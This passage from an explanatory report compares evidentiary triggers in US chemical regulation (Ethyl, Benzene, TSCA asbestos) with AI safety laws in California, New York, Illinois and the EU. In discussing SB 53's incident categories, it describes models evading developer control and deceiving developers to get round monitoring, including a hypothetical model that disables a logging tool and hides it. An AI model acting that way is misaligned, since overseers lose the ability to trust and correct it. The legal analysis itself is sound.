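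Wright relied on a case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to nearby towns. An appeals court had found that the waste endangered health, based on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that swallowing the fibres caused cancer. But the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote. The EPA had similarly chosen to reduce lead gradually rather than ban it immediately.

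The majority also held that whether a risk is significant is partly a policy question. The EPA could draw conclusions from incomplete data and from "suspected, but not completely substantiated" relationships, although it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

The manufacturers' last argument was that regulators could act only if lead from exhaust was dangerous "in and of itself". Wright answered with a hypothetical in which air and food each contribute 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. Neither amount is a threat alone, but the combined 60 is dangerous. If regulators had to judge each source alone, they could hardly ever control any of them.

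Judge MacKinnon, dissenting, agreed that the law was precautionary but wanted a danger with "a rational, demonstrable basis in fact". He objected to the majority's remark that regulators may have to act on a "slight or nonexistent data base". Judge Wilkey, in another dissent joined by two colleagues, dismissed the argument over the legal standard as semantics. He accepted the EPA's own phrase, "a significant risk of harm", and said the evidence did not meet it.

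Wilkey also attacked the procedure. Every other government department that commented on the EPA's first two scientific reports had criticised them. The agency then turned to new studies, some of which became available only weeks before the final rule, while a court order gave it thirty days to decide. By Wilkey's count, it received just one substantive critique of the third report before issuing the rule. The majority thought the industry had been given enough access to the new studies. But Wilkey's complaint applies to any low trigger, because when a regulator does not have to prove harm, open criticism of its evidence becomes one of the few checks on a bad decision.

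Congress sided with the majority in 1977, when it rewrote the Act's main health triggers to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. Later data also supported the EPA. Average blood lead in the United States fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded gasoline.

### "More likely than not": the Benzene case

Four years after *Ethyl*, a different statute led to a stricter test. Benzene, an ingredient of gasoline and many industrial chemicals, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm.

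OSHA had little direct evidence about leukaemia at 10 ppm. It relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens, which presumed that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. This absolute rule did not come from Congress, whose statute allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". A separate provision on toxic materials told OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health".

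In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens reasoned in the leading opinion that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. OSHA first had to find that the workplace posed a significant risk. Stevens and two colleagues added that the agency had to show this was "at least more likely than not", and that industry did not have to disprove it.

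As in *Roberge*, the risk itself can be far below 50%, because "more likely than not" describes only how well OSHA must support its finding that the risk is significant. Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapour that contained 2% benzene killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left the agency to judge risks between these two figures.

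The size of the risk also depends on the period over which it is measured. An industry witness estimated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. If those 30,000 people all worked for 45 years, that would come to at most 15 deaths, or one in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's second example.

Stevens said the test would not paralyse regulators, because OSHA did not need scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, which meant "risking error on the side of overprotection". It could also require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and use the results to check whether the limit was strict enough. Justice Powell, who supplied a fourth vote for much of the opinion, did not think OSHA had to put a number on the risk if no known method could produce one.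 Justice Rehnquist provided the fifth vote against the rule because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice between lives and costs to the agency.

Justice Marshall wrote for the four dissenters. OSHA had found that leukaemia could take from two to more than 20 years to appear, and that nobody had kept reliable records of past exposure, so the data needed to measure the risk at low levels would not exist for the foreseeable future. Marshall said the ruling put the burden of medical uncertainty "squarely on the shoulders of the American worker". He also predicted that officials forced to produce a figure would base it on arbitrary assumptions and so "deceive the public" about how much they knew.

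But he recognised that, under a mild reading of the decision, OSHA could reissue the same rule with better reasons. OSHA did so in 1987. It estimated that exposure to 10 ppm over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the risk in Stevens's example, and set the limit at 1 ppm. OSHA has since treated a risk of one in a thousand as a working benchmark for other substances.

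The stricter test contributed to a nine-year delay in tightening the benzene limit, during which the law still allowed exposures at the old level. OSHA caused some of that delay itself by relying on its policy when it might have defended an estimate of the risk. The new analysis also had a benefit, because workers and employers could learn from it how large the agency thought the danger was.

### Different standards for different duties

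The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals in general and does not use a single trigger. Its wording varies with what the company or the EPA has to do:

| Duty or decision | Wording |
|---|---|
| A company must inform the EPA immediately | It has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a "substantial risk" |
| Companies must test a chemical | It "may present an unreasonable risk", and existing data are insufficient |
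| The EPA must restrict a chemical (1976 to 2016) | There is "a reasonable basis to conclude" that it "presents or will present an unreasonable risk" |
| The EPA must restrict a chemical (since 2016) | It "presents an unreasonable risk" |
| The EPA may clear a new chemical without conditions (since 2016) | It is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" |

The D.C. Circuit interpreted the testing trigger in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988). The EPA wanted manufacturers to test 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a chemical used to make other products. It had some evidence that the acid was toxic, and it inferred that workers were exposed to it from how people made and used it. The industry argued that the EPA first had to show that exposure was more likely than not.

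The judges disagreed. The EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that the acid was toxic enough, and exposure great enough, to create an unreasonable risk. Even rare or one-time exposure could be enough if a single dose might do harm. Companies could defeat an inference of exposure only with evidence that the chance of such exposure was merely theoretical. Congress had written "may" because the duty was meant to obtain missing information, and requiring strong evidence before anyone had run the tests would have defeated that purpose.

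Even this low trigger was hard to use, because the EPA still had to assemble some evidence on each chemical and issue a formal rule that companies could challenge in court. Government auditors later reported that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when the agency began its reviews.

The trigger for restrictions proved hard to meet in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a case before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA had issued a rule to phase out nearly all products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the calculation method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

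The judges accepted that asbestos kills, but they set aside most of the ban because the statute also required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" restriction that would give adequate protection. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing more, but had not worked out the costs and benefits of the measures in between, such as warning labels. The judges also criticised it for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, including the possibility that asbestos-free brakes would work less well. For a few products, they calculated that the ban would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years, which they noted was fewer than the number of people who would die from swallowing toothpicks in that time.

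So the EPA lost over asbestos, even though hardly anyone disputed that it was dangerous. The agency did not complete another ban of an existing chemical under that section before Congress amended the law in 2016. A drafter can choose a moderate standard for the danger and still make a duty almost unusable by attaching a condition to the remedy.

The amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now considers cost only when it chooses a restriction, not when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. Congress also let the agency order testing needed for a risk evaluation without first finding that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. For new chemicals, Congress required the EPA to reach a conclusion about safety before manufacture begins. Previously, a company could generally go ahead if the agency did not act within a review period.

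In March 2024 the EPA used its revised powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that US companies still imported. Some uses had to end within months, but plants that use asbestos to make chlorine had five to twelve years to stop. Industry groups challenged the rule, again in the Fifth Circuit. The EPA told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider parts of the ban, then abandoned that plan in July and left the rule in place while the lawsuit continued.

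### How far the comparison with AI goes

The main scientific difficulty is similar for chemicals and AI. OSHA had to reason from heavily exposed workers to lightly exposed ones, much as the developer in the earlier example must reason from volunteers to a real attacker. Both inferences rely on assumptions that the data cannot settle, and *Ethyl* and the Benzene case both allow a regulator to choose cautious assumptions if it can defend them.

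The structure of the Toxic Substances Control Act would also suit frontier AI. The volunteers' results provide a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting that the model could guide a novice, so a "may present" trigger would require a larger study. A "presents" trigger for restricting the model would probably have to wait for that study's results. As with chemicals, the company has the product and most of the information about it, so a regulator that needs strong evidence before it can demand a test may never get that evidence.

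The Delaney Clause shows the risk of tying a drastic duty to whatever a test can detect. Scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, according to the cosmetics industry's count in *Public Citizen*. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are likely to improve too, so a rule that banned any model shown to help with a weapon, however trivially, would cover more models each year. Users of a banned model might also switch to one with weaker safeguards, as cosmetics makers might switch from a banned dye to a more toxic one.

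*Ethyl* raises a problem with the usual definition of uplift, which counts only what a model adds to existing resources. That is close to the lead industry's argument that each source should count alone. If every new model adds only slightly to what the previous ones offered, none may reach the threshold, even though together they make an attack much easier. A regulator that followed Judge Wright would look at the total and ask whether the new model contributes significantly to it.

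The comparison is weaker for numbers. OSHA's rule covered about 629,000 workers, so a one-in-a-thousand risk to each would mean roughly 629 deaths, spread over decades and visible in medical records. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a single attack that kills 629,000 people has the same expected toll, but most likely nobody would die, leaving no deaths to check the estimate against. Stevens's benchmark describes the risk to an individual worker and is little help in deciding what chance of a catastrophe a society should accept.

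An attacker may also look for a way around a model's safeguards, whereas benzene does not adapt to precautions. Benzene was the same substance in 1987 as in 1978, so OSHA could return with a better analysis of the same risk. Users can modify some AI models or connect them to new tools, and developers release new models within months. A regulator that took nine years over a model, as OSHA did with benzene, would be ruling on a product that hardly anyone still used.

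Finally, chemical regulators can often correct a mistake by reducing exposure, as the EPA did with lead. Stevens relied on this when he suggested medical tests for workers exposed to benzene below the limit, because employers could move the most susceptible people before they suffered permanent damage. A company that runs a model on its own computers can similarly limit harm by watching for misuse and withdrawing access. But once it has published the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy, it cannot get them back. A trigger that applies only once a significant risk is more likely than not could then leave the regulator with no effective remedy.

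## California, New York and Illinois: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislators first tried to avoid irreversible mistakes by requiring developers to rule out danger before training a model. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature amended it ten times and passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that became law. By then the drafters had dropped the requirement to rule out danger, and SB 53 requires most incident reports only after someone has been hurt.

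### Excluding the possibility of danger

SB 1047 applied to the largest models, mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations. An early draft, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, required developers to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, they had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for possible changes to the model after training.

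Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model.

A developer who could make the determination avoided most of the bill's duties. Other developers had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and certify their compliance every year. In April 2024 the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, but kept the same test.

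That test put the burden of proof on the developer. The word "reasonably" kept it from being absolute, but the developer still had to exclude a mere possibility. A developer who estimated a 5% chance that a planned model could guide a novice through making a pathogen would have struggled to exclude that possibility.

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" in April. The June 5 amendment to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced the test with a requirement that a developer provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The amended text does not record who asked for the change, but it includes a reply to critics stating that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The developer with the 5% estimate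 might have met this version of the test.

### Dropping the exemption

The exemption lasted only two more weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, gives the reasons. CalChamber had complained that developers had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had decided it was safe.

That was an exaggeration. Under the June 5 text, developers could train without the exemption if they took on the full set of duties. They could also claim the exemption without running any tests. As *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains, they could argue that the planned model would be weaker than an existing one that either already had the exemption or plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

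The committee nevertheless agreed that requiring an assessment of a model that did not yet exist was confusing. It also reasoned that exempting some models above the compute threshold made little sense, because the bill assumed that all such models were inherently risky. The change was probably worst for developers behind the frontier, who could no longer avoid the duties by pointing to stronger models already in use.

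The committee then dropped the term "hazardous capability" and rewrote the bill around the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon. A developer's safety protocol now had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill thus set both how much risk was too much ("unreasonable risk") and how sure the developer had to be of staying below that level ("reasonable assurance"). Justice Stevens had drawn the same distinction in the Benzene case, when he required OSHA to show that a "significant risk" was more likely than not.

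Another amendment replaced the word "refrain" with an outright prohibition. Under the June 5 text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. After checking a dictionary, the committee worried that the word might only require developers to try their best.

### From assurance to care

In July Anthropic (2024), one of the developers the bill targeted, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected to the state suing developers over inadequate assurance before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its own safety framework, and the company still found many ambiguities in it during the first product launch it covered.

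Anthropic wanted the state to act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had used "reasonable care".

Wiener's August amendments adopted much of this. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout and listed the quality of the protocol among the factors that courts should consider. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, justified the new standard on the grounds that models can behave in unexpected ways, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing negligence law.

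Assurance concerns the result of a developer's work, while care concerns how the work was done. The developer with forty volunteers and two disagreeing biologists has no assurance, but it may well have taken reasonable care if other sensible developers would have run the same trial and added the same safeguards.

Opinions differ on why the stricter standard disappeared. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) partly blames opponents who claimed that developers would have to "prove" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, even though the bill expressly did not require certainty. It predicts that the change would make safety work less rigorous and the law more predictable. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a report that many of the amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic's letter seems the better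 explanation, since the list of factors in the final bill closely follows the company's proposal.

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom still prohibited releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban did not mention reasonable care, so a careful developer could have broken it. But the August amendments had limited the main civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer took an unreasonable risk that did neither, the state's main option was to ask a court for an injunction, which Calvin described as a high bar.

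### The veto

Newsom objected to the bill's compute threshold, not to its wording on care or risk. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. He also complained that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems.

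The complaint about false alarms was only partly fair. A large, harmless model would have needed a protocol, tests and an annual audit, but the ban on release depended on the risk the model posed.

Newsom wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The law he signed exactly a year later fits these principles awkwardly. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller companies' models might also pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and might require another law.

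### How SB 53 defines catastrophic risk

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the International AI Safety Report in its analysis of SB 53 in July 2025. According to the report, precautions based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but by the time the evidence is stronger it may be too late for them to work. SB 53 addresses this dilemma mainly by requiring developers to disclose information, and it does not prohibit the release of any model.

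A catastrophic risk, as noted earlier, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts such harm only if it comes from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
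- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". The word "material" limits both the risk and the model's contribution, so a model could not meet the test if an attack is too improbable or if the model would add too little to it.

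The July draft separately defined "dangerous capability", and a catastrophic risk had to involve one. By September, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments had merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk. This arguably makes the test easier to meet, because a court has less reason to demand separate proof that the model has the capability and can treat the chance that it does as part of the overall risk.

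The new definition is narrower in another respect. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the final law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack that did $2 billion of damage would probably fall outside the definition if a criminal gang closely directed the model. However, the final law broadened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

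### What a model adds to other sources

Legislators also had to decide how to treat information that people could find elsewhere. SB 1047 originally counted a harm only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The committee pointed out that this might exclude stabbings by a robot, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee therefore limited the exception to publicly accessible information.

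In August 2024 the drafters narrowed the exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for making and releasing a bioweapon. The papers may be public, but an ordinary person could not have put them together, so the harm would still count.

SB 53 makes an exception for information that the public can already find elsewhere in "a substantially similar form", unless the other source is a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. Scattered papers are probably not similar enough to a step-by-step guide to qualify. A developer also cannot claim the exception because a competitor's model already gives the same answer. This partly avoids the problem in *Ethyl*, where the lead industry wanted regulators to judge each source alone. But if someone posts a model's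 answer on a public website, later developers may be able to treat it as public information. The committee noticed this gap in SB 1047 in 2024.

### Which duties depend on the definition

Large developers must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and how they respond. This duty depends on computing power and revenue, so it applies even if nobody suspects any danger. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If they assess risks from using their models internally, they must send summaries of those assessments to the state, normally every three months.

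Developers set their own thresholds, but they must follow their frameworks or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each company therefore writes much of the trigger that applies to it. For example, if a company's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that can "significantly help" a novice, the Attorney General can sue the company for not applying them. The Attorney General has no such claim if the framework doesn't cover novices.

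The July draft would have required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model if the release "would pose a catastrophic risk". The final law omits this duty. Developers would rarely have admitted that the condition applied, but the duty would have made it harder to release a risky model without explanation.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The 15-day duty to report a "critical safety incident", which developers owe to the state's Office of Emergency Services, covers four kinds of event. Three of them became narrower between July and September 2025:

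| Incident | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights without permission | Reportable without any harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Only if harm results | Only if harm results |
| The developer loses control of the model | Only if it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
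| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable without any harm or added risk | Only if the way it does so "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

In its September analysis, the committee attributes the bill's narrowing to concerns among opponents, who included several technology trade groups. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that one of the bill's co-sponsors said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

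Deception is now the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. If a model working on a company's own software switched off a logging tool and hid what it did, the July draft would have required a report. Under the final law, the developer could argue that the model was taking a shortcut on a routine task, and that this does not demonstrate any greater risk of a mass-casualty attack. A safety researcher might answer that a model that hides a shortcut could hide something worse. The statute does not specify how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material", or what would demonstrate it.

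The law also does not specify whether harm from a materialised catastrophic risk must reach the threshold that defines such a risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If an attack carried out with a model's help killed ten people, a cautious developer would report it, but another might argue that the catastrophic risk never materialised.

### Example: stolen weights

A developer finds that someone has copied the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody has been hurt.

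The final text of SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, which it very probably did. The July draft of SB 53 would have required a report within 15 days, regardless of the model's capabilities. SB 53 as enacted requires the developer to report a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury and the developer discovers this.

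SB 53's 24-hour rule applies to critical safety incidents that pose an "imminent risk" of death or serious injury. The risk of a single death is enough, but the event must already be a critical safety incident, so the rule still doesn't cover a theft of model weights that has not hurt anyone. Except in cases of deception by a model, it therefore applies mainly when some harm has already occurred and more is about to follow.

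The developer could still call the police voluntarily, and probably would. But the legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should warn the government when models "may pose a threat to the public". A theft of dangerous weights is surely such a threat, so the final definition falls short of that purpose.

All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only those with more than $500 million in revenue.

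### Lower standards for whistleblowers

SB 53 makes it easier for employees to raise concerns than for the state to demand a report. Safety staff who have "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" may report it to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers with power over the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, which employees may use with only a good-faith belief that such a danger exists.

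In the July draft, an employee needed reasonable cause to believe only that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The requirement of a "specific and substantial danger" came later, and the final law also dropped contractors from the protections.

The law's retaliation provisions are unusually clear about the standard of proof. An employee who sues must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court needs only reasonable cause to order temporary protection.

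Whistleblower reports could therefore reveal dangers that the incident rules don't cover. An employee who learns that model weights were stolen may have good grounds to warn the Attorney General, although the company is not required to report the theft.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with wording much closer to SB 1047's. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a ban on releasing a model if its developer had concluded that it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which left the decision to the company that wanted to sell the model.

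The bill's reporting duty was broader than California's. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill defined a safety incident as either a known case of critical harm or an event that gives "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of it. The qualifying events included theft of the weights, a failure of controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The developer had 72 hours to report after learning of the incident, or of facts that would support a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred.

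"Demonstrable evidence" and "reasonable belief" are in tension because the first requires something a developer could show to others, while the second covers a well-grounded suspicion. The two can still work together when a developer suspects a theft but has not confirmed it. The developer must then report if it reasonably believes that the theft happened and that such a theft would demonstrably add to the risk.

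Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. In New York, a governor can negotiate such changes before signing a bill, and the legislature passes them in a separate bill after the signing. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

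Amendments to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the original article. The new text omits the ban on risky releases and the phrase "demonstrable evidence". It copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and all four kinds of critical safety incident, so in New York, too, stolen model weights are not reportable until somebody is hurt.

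New York kept its own deadline and standard of proof. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a developer there might argue that it discovered nothing until it finished investigating. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief, even if it avoids concluding that an incident occurred.

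In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsor presented this as a major improvement on California's law. It helps, but less than it would have under the original definition. When the definition of an incident requires death or injury, the developer will often know that people have been hurt but may doubt whether its model was responsible. "Reasonable belief" will make a difference when the developer has that doubt. If police find instructions from a stolen model on the computer of someone who has released a toxin, the developer will probably have to report within three days, without waiting for proof that the attacker used them.

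### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same kinds of incident for all three states. Developers in Illinois must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, or alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

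The main addition is an annual independent third-party audit, which no state had previously required. It applies to large developers from January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements for its framework, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. SB 1047 would also have required annual audits. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have introduced them in 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill.

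The audit requirement depends only on a developer's size, so it applies even if no one has shown that a model is dangerous. This makes the audit a useful check on triggers that companies write and apply themselves. An auditor could notice that a developer had set a threshold for how much a model helps novices, then treated an inconclusive trial as proof that the model was below it. But a compliance audit will not necessarily reveal that the threshold was too high.

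### The tests compared

The table lists the main duties in the state bills and laws. "Standard of proof" here includes how sure a developer or employee must be before acting, because they usually apply the test long before any court does.

| Duty | Fact at issue | Degree of likelihood | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047 (vetoed)** | | | |
| Take on the full duties unless exempt (early drafts) | Hazardous capability | A "possibility" is enough | Developer must "reasonably exclude" it |
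| Same (June 5, 2024) | Hazardous capability | None stated | Developer must give "reasonable assurance" that it is absent |
| Withhold a model (final text) | Critical harm | "Unreasonable risk" | None stated |
| Report in 72 hours (final text) | Event that increases the risk of critical harm | Any increase, if demonstrable | "Reasonable belief" |
| **SB 53** | | | |
| Publish and follow a framework | Computing power and revenue | None | None stated |
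| Summarise risk assessments | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Developer's own assessment |
| Report stolen weights or loss of control in 15 days | Death or bodily injury | Must have happened | "Discovering" the incident |
| Report a materialised catastrophic risk in 15 days | Resulting harm | Must have happened | "Discovering" the incident |
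| Report deception by a model in 15 days | Deception outside a relevant test | "Materially increased" catastrophic risk | Conduct must "demonstrate" the increase |
| Alert an authority in 24 hours | Critical safety incident that threatens death or serious injury | "Imminent risk" | "Discovers" |
| Protect staff who warn the authorities | Danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | "Specific and substantial" | "Reasonable cause to believe" |
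| Provide an anonymous internal channel | Same danger | "Specific and substantial" | Good-faith belief |
| **RAISE Act** | | | |
| Withhold a model (as passed) | Critical harm | "Unreasonable risk" | Developer's determination |
| Report in 72 hours (as passed) | Critical harm, or an event that increases its risk | Any increase | "Demonstrable evidence" of the increase; "reasonable belief" in the incident |
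| Report in 72 hours (as amended) | Same incidents as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Determination or "reasonable belief" |
| **Illinois SB 315** | | | |
| Report in 72 hours | Same incidents as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | KPMG lists only the deadline |
| Undergo an annual audit | Size of the developer | None | None |

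## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats compute as evidence that a model is dangerous, so the regulator doesn't have to prove the danger before the model's developer, whom the Act calls the "provider", owes safety duties. The provider can try to rebut this evidence. SB 53, by contrast, doesn't let a developer whose model passes the compute threshold avoid the law by showing that the model is harmless.

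### From compute to systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

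The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to such capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and security. Neither definition sets a minimum probability of harm.

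The developer with forty volunteers would therefore have duties before the trial began, if its model was above the threshold. It would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. An inconclusive result would not remove any of these duties.

### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of the time when "it becomes known that it will be met". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the deadline is early because training takes a lot of planning and providers allocate the computing resources in advance.

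Suppose a provider commits in March to a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, which starts in June and passes the threshold in July. The two-week notification period would probably start in March. A provider that plans to use 9 × 10^24 operations, and might extend the run if the results are good, does not yet know that it will pass the threshold, so it need not notify anyone. Knowledge is a demanding standard, but it is workable here because the provider controls how much compute it uses.

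The duty also covers models below the threshold that have high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. This route is harder to apply because the Act does not specify how many benchmarks a smaller model must do well on, or how strong the evidence must be, before the two-week notification period begins. Under the compute threshold, a provider can tell when a training run passes 10^25 operations.

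### Rebutting the classification

Along with the notification, the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments don't demonstrate this, the Commission must reject them, and the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, but the Act doesn't explain how much substantiation is sufficient.

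On its face, Article 52 lets a provider concede that a model is highly capable and still argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines seem narrower. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects the provider to base its argument on the model's capabilities. A provider whose inefficient training run produced a model far behind the leaders would have a good argument, and a stronger one than a provider whose model matches the leaders but has strong filters against misuse.

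The volunteers' trial would not be enough for a rebuttal. The trial did not establish that the model helps novices, but this does not prove that the model gives them no help, and the trial tested only one danger.

### Designation and alerts

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, including one whose provider failed to notify it. The criteria, which are in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results, autonomy and market impact (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The annex adds a presumption that a model has a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Kierans and colleagues complain that it is unclear what would lead the Commission to designate a model, apart from the number of business users and the model's size.

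The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A better analysis of the old test results would probably not qualify.

The Commission may also act on an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), and the alert must describe the facts and reasons.

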